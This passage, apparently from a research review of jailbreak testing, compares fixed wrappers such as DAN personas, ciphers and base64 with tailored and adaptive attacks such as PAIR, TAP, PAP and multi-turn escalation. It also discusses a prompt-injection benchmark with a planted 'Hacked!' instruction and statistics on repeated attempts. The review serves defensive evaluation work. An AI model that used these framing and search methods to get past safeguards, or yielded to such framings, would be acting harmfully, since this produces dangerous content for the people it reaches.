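They used these attackers to compare two defences that train a model to treat a disguised request like the plain version. One matches the model's outputs on the two versions, and the other matches its internal activity. Both greatly reduced the success of static jailbreak prompts. Against the trained attackers, the defence based on internal activity kept success near zero on three of the five models, while the one based on outputs was much less reliable. Testing with static prompts alone would have made the two defences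 look more alike than they are.

Reinforcement learning does not guarantee tailored prompts, however, because the reward depends on the response and not on how well the frame fits the request. If one frame works for nearly every training request, the attacker model may learn to use it for all requests, and training will have used a lot of compute to find a fixed wrapper.

### Between a wrapper and a tailored prompt

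The methods above mix fixed and tailored parts. PAIR starts each stream from one of three instruction templates, based on logical appeal, endorsement by an authority, or role play. The templates are the same for every request. Only the text the attacker model writes is specific to the request, such as a role-play character who has a reason to discuss locks. Success varies with the template, so even a tailored attack depends partly on a template chosen in advance.

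*A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HILL, a method that rewrites each request in the same few steps as a question a curious student might ask. The prompts average 25 words, compared with about 80 for PAP and PAIR. Luo and colleagues took only the last prompt from each PAIR search and sent it once. This gave each method one response, but it removed the revision against the current target that makes PAIR adaptive.

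*GUARD* (2024) starts from pieces of existing jailbreaks. One model assembles the pieces into a coherent role-play scene, a second compares the target's response with a default answer prepared in advance, and a third suggests changes to make the two less alike. A response scores better the less it resembles the default answer, but it may simply be confused or irrelevant, so a good score is weaker evidence of harm than a judge's reading of the response.

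RoleBreaker, from *Evading LLMs’ Safety Boundary with Adaptive Role-Play Jailbreaking* (2025), combines an adaptive search over role-play prompts with an analysis of the target's internal representations to find roles in which the model stops refusing. On seven open models, it succeeded 87.3% of the time on average, with an average of 4.0 attempts. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of commercial models, so for GPT-4.1, GLM-4 and Gemini 2.0 the researchers used a summary of what had worked on the open models. The average success rate was 84.3%, with 4.3 attempts. These figures suggest that a poor result from one role-play wrapper is weak evidence about role play in general, since a different role may succeed after a few tries, though some attacks can take more tries than the average.

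#### One character for all requests, or one for each

In an older experiment, *Visual-RolePlay* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested request-specific and universal versions of the same attack on models that accept images as well as text. Each image showed a character, a short description of that character and the harmful question. A fixed text told the model to answer as the person in the picture. In the request-specific version, a language model invented a new character for every question, while the universal version used one character throughout.

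The table gives the percentage of requests for which the jailbreak worked, using the same test set of about 400 requests. The universal character came from a search against one of two models, LLaVA or Qwen-VL.

| Target model | New character for each request | Universal character from LLaVA | Universal character from Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 38.00 | 45.00 | 38.00 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 29.50 | 33.00 | 31.75 |
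| OmniLMM-12B | 28.50 | 24.50 | 20.00 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 28.25 | 28.25 | 28.00 |

When tested on the model used in the search, the universal character beat the request-specific ones by 7 points on LLaVA and about 2 on Qwen-VL. It did worse than them on OmniLMM, which neither search had used, and practically the same on InternVL. Small gaps here mean little because Ma and colleagues report the request-specific results inconsistently. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 24.50% instead of 28.25% for InternVL and 31.25% instead of 28.50% for OmniLMM.

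The two versions also took very different amounts of work. The request-specific characters were first drafts, written without feedback from the target. To find a universal character, Ma and colleagues generated about 30 candidates over five rounds, tested them on batches of 256 training requests, improved the best ones and chose the final one using a separate validation set. Their result therefore compares a carefully tuned wrapper with quick tailoring. It shows that tailoring doesn't automatically beat a fixed frame, at least on these models from 2024, but it can't show how well request-specific characters would have done with the same effort.

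### What a human writer adds

Human writers can bring knowledge of the subject. Someone who knows locks also knows who normally asks about lock X, what that person would already understand and which detail they would need. The writer can use this to give the question a plausible purpose, where a general-purpose attacker model may supply only a job title. A writer who knows the subject can also tell whether an answer is right. A judge may accept a confident but useless explanation and end the search, whereas a locksmith would notice a missing step and ask about it. Experience with jailbreaks also helps, as the expert-chosen combinations in the FAR.AI tests suggest.

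People can also spread a request over several turns, starting with harmless questions and using the model's responses to decide when to go further. Zeng and colleagues note that persuasion between people usually takes several turns and mixes several techniques, while their method uses one technique in one message.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues provide some evidence on pacing. One of their baselines was Crescendo, a human-designed attack that escalates gradually over several turns. On gpt-oss-120B, it reached a harm score of 4 or more on 56% of requests, compared with 8% for a stock collection of human-written jailbreaks. On the weaker Qwen3-8B, the stock jailbreaks reached 100%, while Crescendo stayed below 80% on every model. Pacing seems to matter more when a model already resists the well-known prompts. Crescendo earned the top score on only 8% to 24% of requests, depending on the model,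 so gradual escalation often produced only part of what the request asked for. An expert improvising against the target might have pressed for the missing part, but the test did not include one.

### Where automated tailoring fails

Most chat models have had safety training, so an attacker model may refuse when asked to disguise a harmful question. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned their own paraphrasing model for this reason. Chao and colleagues compared three attacker models against Vicuna-13B. GPT-3.5, by far the largest, succeeded on 69% of requests, compared with 88% for Mixtral and 78% for a copy of Vicuna itself. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered, along with trouble producing the required output format. If a tester records the attacker model's refusals as failed attacks, the results will overstate the target's resistance.

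An attacker model may also lack the ability to write effective prompts. Vicuna needed 20 responses per success, while Mixtral needed 10. Even Mixtral depended on guidance. In a separate test, its success rate fell from 93% to 76% when Chao and colleagues removed the worked examples from its instructions, and its prompts tended to be more direct and less inventive. But an attacker model can be less capable than its target. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to write the conversations that jailbroke gpt-oss-120B, a model with about 15 times as many parameters. Qwen3-8B had up to 100 attempts per request and received detailed feedback on each attempt.

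Longer searches can also become repetitive. When Chao and colleagues ran PAIR for more than 50 rounds, its performance dropped because the attacker model kept generating much the same prompt. Ninety attempts in one stream are therefore less useful than 90 spread over 30 streams, and a limit on responses doesn't show how many different ideas an attack tried. Adding more kinds of framing doesn't always help. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tested up to nine, and the versions with more than five did no better than the smaller sets.

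The hardest failure to notice is a prompt that works because it asks for something milder than the original request. An attacker model can always make refusals less likely by softening the request, and each revision may move a little further from the original. One rewrite that Zeng and colleagues print asks only for a high-level description of the chemistry behind a weapon, which is much less than instructions for making one. TAP's evaluator checks for this drift before a prompt reaches the target, but it is also a language model and can miss a gradual change.

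Luo and colleagues' rewriting instructions include an automatic check of whether an answer to the new prompt would still serve the original request, and people then reviewed the prompts. They also reviewed the prompts from the competing methods and counted any that had clearly drifted from the original request as failures, even if the target answered. A tester who looked only for refusals would count those answered prompts as successes.

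## How large the gap is on the same requests

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used the same requests and judges for fixed and tailored prompts, so the gap between them can be estimated. Franco attacked three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 requests from ten categories of harm.

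### Four attacks on three models

The static attack, built with the jailbreak toolkit h4rm3l, put every request through six fixed transformations: base64 encoding, a character cipher, splitting the request into pieces, adding worked examples, a DAN-style persona, and a frame that asks for a Wikipedia article. The other three attacks, PAP, PAIR and TAP from the previous section, tailored prompts to each request. PAP sent a single rewrite, using persuasion strategies such as authority, role play and hypotheticals. PAIR ran up to twelve rounds in eight parallel streams. TAP, the tree search, ran for three rounds, making three revisions of each prompt and keeping the best four prompts.

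An open-weight model without the usual refusals wrote the prompts, so refusals by the attacker could not lower the rates. During each attack, a fast scorer flagged apparent successes. Five judge models from five companies then assessed every flagged response, and Franco counted it only if at least four of them rated it harmful. The judges did not assess successes that the scorer missed, so the rates are probably somewhat low.

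| Attack | Most responses per request | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six static transformations | 6 | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | not run |
| PAP | 1 | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| PAIR | 96 | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | abandoned |
| TAP | 24 | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |

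Franco's version of TAP would send at most 24 prompts over its three rounds (3, 9 and 12), assuming it follows the published algorithm.

On Opus 4.8, the success rate rises from 0.17% for static text to 3.00% for one tailored prompt and 8.52% for an adaptive search. On Fable 5, the corresponding rates are 0.04%, 0.42% and 5.02%. A tester who ran only the static attack would have found almost nothing wrong with either model. The first version of the study, from June 2026, used three judges and a simple majority, and reported 0.18%, 3.67% and 11.51% for Opus 4.8. The rates depend on the judges, but the order of the three attacks was the same in both versions.

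PAIR is harder to compare because its runs were incomplete. They covered 38 of 55 subcategories of harm on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5, where a software fault stopped the run. Franco abandoned the Fable 5.1 run because of its cost, after the first attempt used up the available credit. The study calls PAIR's 4.70% success rate on Fable 5 a lower bound, but only the count of 177 successes is one, because the missing subcategories could have raised or lowered the rate. In the three categories that PAIR appears to have covered fully on Fable 5, it succeeded on 156 requests and TAP succeeded on 117. TAP's higher overall rate is therefore not evidence that it is the stronger attack on the same requests.

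### Six attempts count as six

The percentages in the table have different denominators. For PAP and TAP, an attempt is one request, no matter how many responses the search produced. For the static attack, each request counts six times, once for each transformation. This makes the static rate lower than it would be if Franco had counted each request once.

The 80 static successes on Opus 4.8 can have involved at most 80 different requests, so the union coverage of the six transformations was at most

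80 / 7,826 = 1.02%.

The static attack's 80 successes covered between 14 and 80 requests, depending on how often its six transformations broke the same request. TAP broke 667 requests, so its advantage over the static attack is between 8-fold and 48-fold. Based on the raw percentages, it would be 50-fold. On Fable 5, the advantage is at least 23-fold, compared with an apparent 139-fold.

The correction matters most for PAP. Its lead over the static attack falls from about 18-fold to a minimum of about 3-fold on Opus 4.8, and from about 12-fold to a minimum of about 2-fold on Fable 5. But extra tries can't explain PAP's lead, because PAP had only one response per request and the static attack had six, though they could explain part of TAP's lead.

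The lead also depends on the kind of request. These are the numbers of successes on Opus 4.8 in four of the ten categories:

| Category | Six static transformations | PAP | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal and economic | 3 | 50 | 117 |
| Cybersecurity | 21 | 51 | 83 |
| Physical safety | 12 | 14 | 59 |
| Child safety | 17 | 22 | 139 |

For fraud and other economic crime, one persuasive prompt did far better than six static transformations. For physical safety, which includes self-harm and drugs, the two performed about equally well, and only the search found many more weaknesses. An average over all 7,826 requests doesn't show this difference, and a different mix of requests would have produced a different gap.

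### Role play among the static attacks

The DAN persona is the only role-play wrapper among the six transformations. Franco gives no separate rate for it, but the total sets an upper limit. Even if DAN had produced all 80 successes on Opus 4.8, it would have succeeded on 1.02% of the requests, about a third of PAP's rate. On Fable 5, DAN's rate is at most 0.22%, compared with 0.42% for PAP. DAN therefore did worse than one tailored prompt on both models, though the counts on Fable 5 are small and the difference there could be narrow.

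That result applies to one very well-known wrapper, which developers have had years to train against. A newly written persona might do better, but the study did not test one. The near-zero rate for the whole static group is also weak evidence about role play, because the group includes ciphers, which hide the words of a request, while a persona leaves them readable. Models may resist the two for unrelated reasons.

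The tailored attack, PAP, could also use role play, along with authority and hypotheticals, and Franco does not separate the strategies there either. The comparison is therefore between an old generic persona, mixed with ciphers and other tricks, and new frames written for each request, some of which were role play. Unlike DAN, the tailored frames fitted the request and were probably new to the target. A tester could separate fit from novelty by putting each request into a persuasive frame written for a different request. If the mismatched prompts worked just as well, novelty would explain the gap.

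The confirmed cases are consistent with the idea that a frame works better when it suits the request. Franco prints the openings of several replies in which Opus 4.8 accepted a frame suited to the topic, such as authorised security testing for a request about hacking. On Fable 5.1, PAP and TAP together succeeded in 45.6% of attempts on psychological manipulation, the highest rate for any subcategory. Franco suggests that such requests are easy to give a plausible professional purpose, such as research on coercion. Franco also says that none of the printed examples works as a plain request, but reports no success rate for plain requests. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the 7,826 requests the models would have answered anyway, or whether the static transformations did worse than plain requests.

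### What the search adds to a tailored prompt

TAP differs from PAP in its instructions to the attacker model, number of tries and use of feedback. Franco's finding that successes come early helps separate the effects of these differences. On Fable 5, 247 of 477 successful searches (52%) succeeded in the first of the three rounds, as did 364 of 670 (54%) on Fable 5.1. These shares are approximate because the totals do not match the 393 and 685 in the study's main results, and 477 is the count from the first version.

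The first round of the published TAP algorithm uses no feedback. If Franco's version works the same way, roughly half of TAP's successes involved tailoring but no adaptation. On Fable 5, that first round succeeded on about six times as many requests as PAP did in the first version of the study (247 against 42), though it used up to three prompts instead of one. Tripling PAP's count to allow for the extra prompts would still give only 126, so TAP's first drafts were probably better suited to Fable 5 than PAP's persuasive rewrites.

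On Fable 5.1 the result was reversed. PAP broke 597 requests with one prompt each, while TAP's first round broke 364. In the criminal and economic category, PAP also broke more requests than TAP's full search, 160 to 115. Across all categories, the full search broke 88 more requests than PAP by the study's own counts, although the study calls PAP the most effective attack on Fable 5.1. An attacker who could use both would presumably do better than with either alone, and the result of a single adaptive attack is not an upper limit on what tailoring can achieve.

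Franco concludes that further rounds help an attacker little. That seems too strong for TAP, where nearly half of the successes came after the first round and the search ended at the third. PAIR had up to twelve rounds, and its successes on Opus 4.8 also came mostly in the first two. But the five judges later confirmed only 15.5% of the PAIR responses that the scorer had flagged on Opus 4.8, so around 1,800 of the 4,346 searches may have stopped at a false success. Some of those searches could have found a real success in their remaining rounds.

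### Unanswered prompts

The models often returned an empty response, which can never count as harmful. Over PAP and TAP together, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. Franco recalculated the rates for the attempts that got an answer:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
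| PAP, answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| TAP, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| TAP, answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Under TAP, the large difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 almost disappears, although the three models stay in the same order. Franco thinks this suggests that Fable 5 resists searches mainly by declining to engage. Under PAP, the models remain far apart, which Franco interprets as a real difference in their resistance to persuasion.

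The adjusted figures exclude empty responses, but an attacker who gets an empty response has failed, so the rate over all attempts is a better estimate of how often the attack succeeds. The models also answered different sets of prompts, so the adjusted rates don't compare them on the same requests. If Fable 5 tended to block the most harmful requests, its 9.74% covers milder requests than the 10.13% for Opus 4.8. Franco gives no adjusted figures for the static attack, so it is unclear how many of its failures were empty responses.

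### A newer attacker for Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1 had a PAP rate of 7.63%, against 0.42% for its predecessor. Some of the increase may reflect better prompts rather than a model that is easier to persuade, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later and used a newer attacker model, Qwen3.8-27B in place of Qwen3-32B.

Franco gives three reasons to think that the attacker does not explain everything. The first is that a stronger attacker should raise all the rates by a similar factor, but Franco reports a 16-fold rise for PAP (18-fold by the study's own counts) and a rise of "exactly zero" for TAP among answered attempts. The TAP figure is wrong, since the rate rose from 9.74% to 12.07%. The premise is also doubtful, because TAP's search can recover from a weak first draft in a way that PAP's single prompt can't, so a stronger attacker might well help PAP more than TAP.

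The second reason, that TAP's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% to 5.49%, is better. A stronger attacker would not cause that drop, so the target itself must have changed, but the drop does not show how much of the rise elsewhere came from the target. The third reason, that the two attackers are similar in size and ancestry, is weak because one belongs to a later generation. Franco accepts that the multiplier is uncertain and that running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would resolve the uncertainty.

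The scorer also changed, but only for TAP on Fable 5.1, where the attacker model scored its own attempts. The judges confirmed 93.8% of the responses it flagged, compared with 59.9% for TAP on Fable 5. A scorer with so few false positives may also have missed more real successes, which would partly explain the small gap between PAP and TAP on Fable 5.1.

The most useful missing result is a static run on Fable 5.1, which would show whether fixed wrappers could have detected the serious decline from the previous version. PAP's rate rose to 7.63%, but a developer who relied on fixed wrappers would have missed the decline if the static rate had stayed near zero. If the static rate had also risen, the wrappers would have provided a low-effort warning, even though the rate itself was far too low.

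### Tailored prompts with and without adaptation

Shah and colleagues make a different comparison in their study of activation consistency training, the defence based on a model's internal activity. Their static jailbreak prompts appear to be rewrites of individual requests, either taken from published PAIR attacks or written by a small Qwen model. They call these prompts fixed templates in an appendix, but the training examples differ from one request to the next. If the test prompts are of the same kind, both sides of the comparison are tailored and differ mainly in adaptation and the number of tries.

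For the adaptive attacks, each trained attacker model got eight sessions of five rounds per request, and a request counted as broken if any of the 40 responses passed the judge's threshold. The table gives the percentage of requests broken by static prompts, then the percentage broken by adaptive prompts.

| Target model | No defence | Output-based defence | Activation-based defence |
|---|---|---|---|
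| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 → 94 | 0.0 → 1 | 4.5 → 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 → 100 | 18.4 → 30 | 0.0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 → 100 | 51.0 → 36 | 2.4 → 14 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 73.5 → 88 | 14.3 → 57 | 11.2 → 33 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 → 97 | 0.0 → 15.3 | 1.0 → 0 |

Without a defence, the gap ranges from about 15 points on Gemma to 82 on GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B looked by far the safest of the five models under static prompts, but that advantage disappeared under adaptive attack. Forty independent tries with a 12.2% chance each would almost always produce at least one success, so the gap on GPT-OSS-20B doesn't necessarily mean the attacker learned much from feedback.

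The static test is less reliable for the defended models because both defences were trained on prompts in the same PAIR style, though for other requests, so a low static rate is partly due to the model having learned to recognise that style. Phi-4-reasoning with the output-based defence resisted every static prompt. The adaptive attacker broke 15.3% of requests overall. It broke 10 of the 15 requests it had practised on, but only about 6% of the other 85. The static rate of 0% therefore greatly understates the success of an attacker who has prepared for a particular request, but is only slightly too low for an attacker who has not.

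But a low static rate was sometimes accurate. With the activation-based defence, Qwen3-8B resisted all the static prompts and all the adaptive attacks. In two cells of the table where the static rate was well above zero, the adaptive attacker did worse than the static prompts. On Qwen3-1.7B with the output-based defence, the static prompts succeeded on 51.0% of requests and the trained attacker on 36%, despite its 40 tries. The error margins overlap, but an attacker who had replayed the static prompts would have reached about 51%. An adaptive attack can miss weaknesses that static prompts expose, especially when training gives it few successes to learn from.

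#### Fixed templates against a trained attacker

The same paper has a purer test of fixed templates, but for prompt injection, a different kind of attack in which the attacker hides an instruction in material the model is processing for someone else. Shah and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark in which the hidden instruction tells the model to start its answer with "Hacked!". They compared four fixed ways of inserting this instruction with an attacker trained to write a suffix for each example.

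On Qwen3-8B with the output-based defence, the fixed templates succeeded 2.5% of the time, while the trained attacker succeeded on 94.4% of examples within eight tries. With the activation-based defence, the figures were 0.7% and 59.3%. Eight tries that each succeeded 2.5% of the time would break at most 20% of examples, so the extra tries can't explain the gap here.

The choice of test also changed which defence looked better on GPT-OSS-20B. The output-based defence did better than the other under the fixed templates (27.6% against 39.3%) but worse under the trained attacker (57.4% against 37.0%). This is strong evidence that fixed templates can mislead a developer about which defence is better, as well as about the absolute level of risk. The result does not carry over directly to role-play jailbreaks, because an injected instruction competes with the user's task and need not ask for anything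 harmful.

### People against automated attacks

The idea that standard tests miss what a determined attacker can do predates these studies. In 2024, at the data company Scale AI, Li, Han and colleagues compared human attackers with six automated attacks in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They used 240 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and versions of Llama-3-8B with different defences. The percentages of requests broken on the three open-source defences were:

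| Defence | People | PAIR alone | Any of the six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, which alters internal activity | 51.7 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| LAT, adversarial training on internal activity | 75.4 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| DeRTa, which trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 87.9 | 29.6 | 68.3 |

Automated attacks succeeded almost equally often against RR and LAT, but people broke LAT far more often than RR. People also succeeded on 70.4% of requests against a fourth defence, Cygnet, whose developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because they did not run the automated attacks on Cygnet themselves and may have used a different system prompt.

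These results are often useful as a warning about automated tests, but they do not measure the advantage of tailored prompts over wrappers. PAIR tailors and adapts its prompts, yet it succeeded on only 5.4% of requests against RR. Besides tailoring their prompts, the human attackers could use many turns, and 91.6% of their successes on HarmBench took more than one. Up to three people could try each request, with 30 minutes each and no limit on messages. The automated attacks had a single turn, although two of them could use the model's internal workings, which the people could not see.

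Li and colleagues say that the results are not a one-to-one comparison and that human testing costs orders of magnitude more. Their scoring was, if anything, stricter for human attacks. After the attacker judged a jailbreak successful, a reviewer and GPT-4o both had to approve it, and GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of those the reviewers had passed.

Subject knowledge may also have mattered. In a separate test, Li and colleagues used a version of the model that had undergone training to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Human attackers recovered the answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, twice the 25.6% for the automated attacks combined. They had no time limit, because they had found the task too hard to do in 30 minutes. None of them had technical experience in biosecurity, which the researchers suggest an effective attacker might need.

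The clearest evidence about fiction in this study comes from comments that the attackers wrote afterwards. One described RR as almost immune to fictional framing. Attackers disagreed about the other defences. On DeRTa, one found fiction far less effective than usual, while another said that it "worked pretty well in general". On LAT, one called the model unusually resistant to fiction, while another had a lot of success with a particular fictional premise. The comments were optional and came from only a few people, so they can't support a success rate. They do suggest that similar fictional frames produced different results on the same defence, depending on the story and the attacker.

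## How the number of attempts changes the comparison

Tailored attacks usually get more tries than fixed wrappers, as TAP did in Franco's tests. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed when it is sent again unchanged. Some of the advantage of tailored attacks may therefore come from the extra tries.

### From one attempt to ninety

Suppose each attempt at the lock request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

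P(success within *K* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

Nguyen and colleagues work through the case where each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p* = 0.01). The chance of at least one success is then about 60% in 90 attempts and 98% in 400. In the original tests of PAIR and PAP, PAIR could draw up to 90 responses per request and PAP up to 400. An attack with 90 tries could therefore score about 60% even if its prompts were no better than a wrapper that scored 1% on a single try.

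That assumes every request is equally easy to break. Suppose half the requests have *p* = 0.02 and the other half can never succeed. The one-attempt success rate is still 1%, but 90 attempts break only about 42% of the requests, and no number of attempts can break more than half. The table adds a case in which *p* varies evenly across requests between 0 and 0.02.

| Requests | 1 attempt | 90 attempts | 400 attempts |
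|---|---|---|---|
| All have *p* = 0.01 | 1% | 60% | 98% |
| *p* spread evenly from 0 to 0.02 | 1% | 54% | 88% |
| Half have *p* = 0.02, half have *p* = 0 | 1% | 42% | 50% |

For a given one-attempt rate, the formula gives the highest rate that independent repetition can reach, and any difference between requests lowers it.

Real requests do differ. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B that made a new random change to the prompt at every attempt. For each of 159 requests taken separately, the success rate rose as the formula predicts. On most of the models, the average over all requests rose much more slowly, roughly as

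−log(ASR after *K* attempts) ≈ *a* × *K*^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model. The cause was a small share of requests with a tiny *p*, which held out for a very long time. Llama 3 8B had no such requests, since all of them broke within the budget, and its average rose faster. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the average follows this curve cleanly. Either way, a one-attempt rate isn't enough to predict the rate after many attempts.

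The same slowdown appears in a tailored attack, the evolutionary search by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues. Its success rate on gpt-oss-120B rose from 40% after ten attempts to 90% after 100, but would have reached 99% if the requests had been equally hard and the attempts independent. On the weaker Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B, going from ten to 20 attempts made very little difference, so the number of attempts matters more when the target is hard to break.

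### One-shot and best-of-*K* rates

A one-shot rate is based on one response per request. A best-of-*K* rate counts a request as broken if any of *K* responses succeeds. With success criteria *s* and *m*(*q*)ₖ as the target's *k*-th response to request *q*, the underlying probabilities are

one-shot: Pr[ *s*( *m*(*q*), *q* ) = 1 ]

best-of-*K*: Pr[ *s*( *m*(*q*)ₖ, *q* ) = 1 for at least one *k* ≤ *K* ].

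Chouldechova and colleagues point out that papers call both measures the attack success rate and sometimes compare one with the other. In their main example, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported 89% for their own attack on Llama-2-13B and 31% for GCG, which optimises a string of characters added to the request. Huang's attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. It used 49 settings with eight responses each, or 392 responses per request, while GCG had only one. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success (*p* = 0.01), at least one of 392 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. A more even comparison would have tried 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced for each request during its search.

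Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of the settings alone. They sent 100 plain requests to Llama-2 chat models and drew 49 responses to each request under every setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (higher temperatures make word choice more random), but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random.

The spread of *p* explains how the success rate over 49 tries can rise while the one-shot rate stays flat. With almost no randomness, the model gives nearly the same response every time, so a request succeeds either always or never, and 49 tries succeed on few requests that a single try doesn't. Added randomness lowers *p* for some requests and raises it slightly above zero for others. The average hardly changes, but repeated tries can succeed on many more requests. On the 7B model, the one-shot rate rose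 more clearly with temperature, so the settings also made single attempts somewhat more effective.

#### Repeating the plain request

A best-of-*K* attack should therefore have to beat the plain request sent *K* times. In the large comparison mentioned earlier, Junjie Chu and colleagues tried each jailbreak about 50 times but the plain requests only once. On Llama-2-7B, the plain requests scored 31%, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each, 83% succeeded at least once.

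The 83% probably overstates what repetition can do in ordinary use. It was measured at a temperature of 2.0, twice the highest Huang and colleagues had tried, on a list that includes requests a model may acceptably answer. The judge also differed from Chu's. Nguyen and colleagues used a more ordinary temperature of 0.8 and sent 50 plain requests to Llama-2-7B 100 times each. According to their model judge, none of the requests succeeded with one response each, but half succeeded at least once in 100 responses. In an informal check by hand, the figure was about 42%.

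More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, independently each time, then by the same formula it has a 39.5% chance of accepting at least one of 50 failed responses to a request. An error rate that hardly affects a one-shot score can therefore greatly inflate a best-of-50 score.

### Three templates or three tries

In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple and colleagues argue that testers should report results for all the versions of an attack they tried. They propose two measures. The variant sensitivity measure compares the best version with the average one:

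VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

A value of 0 means that all versions do equally well, while a value near 1 means that the best one is exceptional. Union coverage is the share of requests broken by at least one version:

UC = requests broken by any version / all requests.

They first applied these measures to PAIR, using 100 HarmBench requests, two small target models and Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker model. They ran each of PAIR's three instruction templates for one, two and three rounds, with a single stream of revisions. The last row of the table, calculated from their rates, shows the union expected if success with one template were unrelated to success with another.

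| Requests broken (%) | Mistral-7B, 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | Qwen3-0.6B, 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 19 | 42 | 53 | 28 | 53 | 61 |
| Logical appeal | 17 | 31 | 55 | 31 | 56 | 64 |
| Authority | 24 | 47 | 69 | 35 | 61 | 75 |
| Union, observed | 48 | 75 | 88 | 66 | 88 | 93 |
| Union, if unrelated | 49 | 79 | 93 | 68 | 92 | 96 |

On Mistral-7B, the authority template was the best of the three and broke 69 of the 100 requests after three rounds, while the three templates together broke 88. Testing only the authority template would have missed 19 requests that another template broke. Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates are complementary, meaning different templates break different requests.

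The one-round results show why that conclusion is premature. Unrelated tries at 19%, 17% and 24% would together break

1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76 ≈ 49%

of the requests, and the observed union is 48%. If each template had broken a separate set of requests, the union would have been 60%. None of the six observed unions is higher than unrelated tries would produce.

This doesn't rule out a tendency for the templates to suit different requests. Some requests are probably harder than others under every template, and this shared difficulty could hide the tendency by making the successes overlap and lowering the union.

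To separate the two explanations, a tester would need to run one template three times. The attacker model writes a new prompt on each run, so a rerun can succeed on requests where the first run failed. Three one-round runs of the authority template could together succeed on anywhere from 24% of the requests, if the same ones succeeded every time, to 56%, if all were equally easy. If the reruns reached about 48%, extra sampling could explain the entire result for the union of three templates. If they reached only 30%, the different framings would explain much of the gap between 30% and 48%. Maple and colleagues used a single stream to keep repeated sampling out of their results, but taking the union of three templates reintroduces it.

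Over three rounds, the union can also use nine responses per request, while the best single template uses at most three. When both were limited to three responses on Mistral-7B, each template did better alone than the union. Revising a prompt for three rounds broke between 53% and 69% of the requests, depending on the template, while trying all three templates once broke 48%. On Qwen3-0.6B, trying all three once broke 66%, and only the authority template did better after three rounds.

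On Mistral-7B, revising the prompts seems to have helped more than repeated attempts alone would have. If each attempt had succeeded independently at the one-round rate, three attempts could have reached at most 47% with role play, 43% with logical appeal and 56% with authority. All three templates exceeded those limits after three rounds of revision, though with only 100 requests the margins could partly be due to chance. On Qwen3-0.6B, the rates are close to the limits calculated the same way, so repetition could explain nearly all of the gain.

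The number of rounds also accounts for most of the variant sensitivity (VSM). Maple and colleagues report a VSM of 0.425 for Mistral-7B and 0.312 for Qwen3-0.6B, but their averages mix one-round and three-round results. Among the three-round results alone, VSM falls to 0.14 and 0.11, so the templates differed much less than the reported values suggest.

#### Thirty-six versions of a cipher attack

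Their other case is bijection learning, which teaches the target a letter code through worked examples and then sends the request in that code. They varied how many letters the code left unchanged and how many examples they gave, for 36 versions.

| Target model | Best version | Mean of 36 | VSM | Union of 36 | Union of the six uncoded versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% | 83% |
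| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% | 31% |

On all three models, the best version left all 26 letters unchanged, so it did not encode the request. Six versions did this and differed only in the number of examples, which makes them close to reruns of one prompt. Those six account for nearly all of the union coverage on Qwen3-0.6B and Mistral-7B. The coded versions added more on Llama-3.1-8B, raising union coverage from 31% to 43%.

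The high VSM values mostly reflect codes that these small models could not follow. On Mistral-7B, VSM is 0.80 for the full set but would be 0.19 for the six uncoded versions alone. A tester can therefore raise VSM by adding versions that never work, and can raise union coverage by adding almost any version, because each one produces another response.

### Attacks with equal numbers of responses

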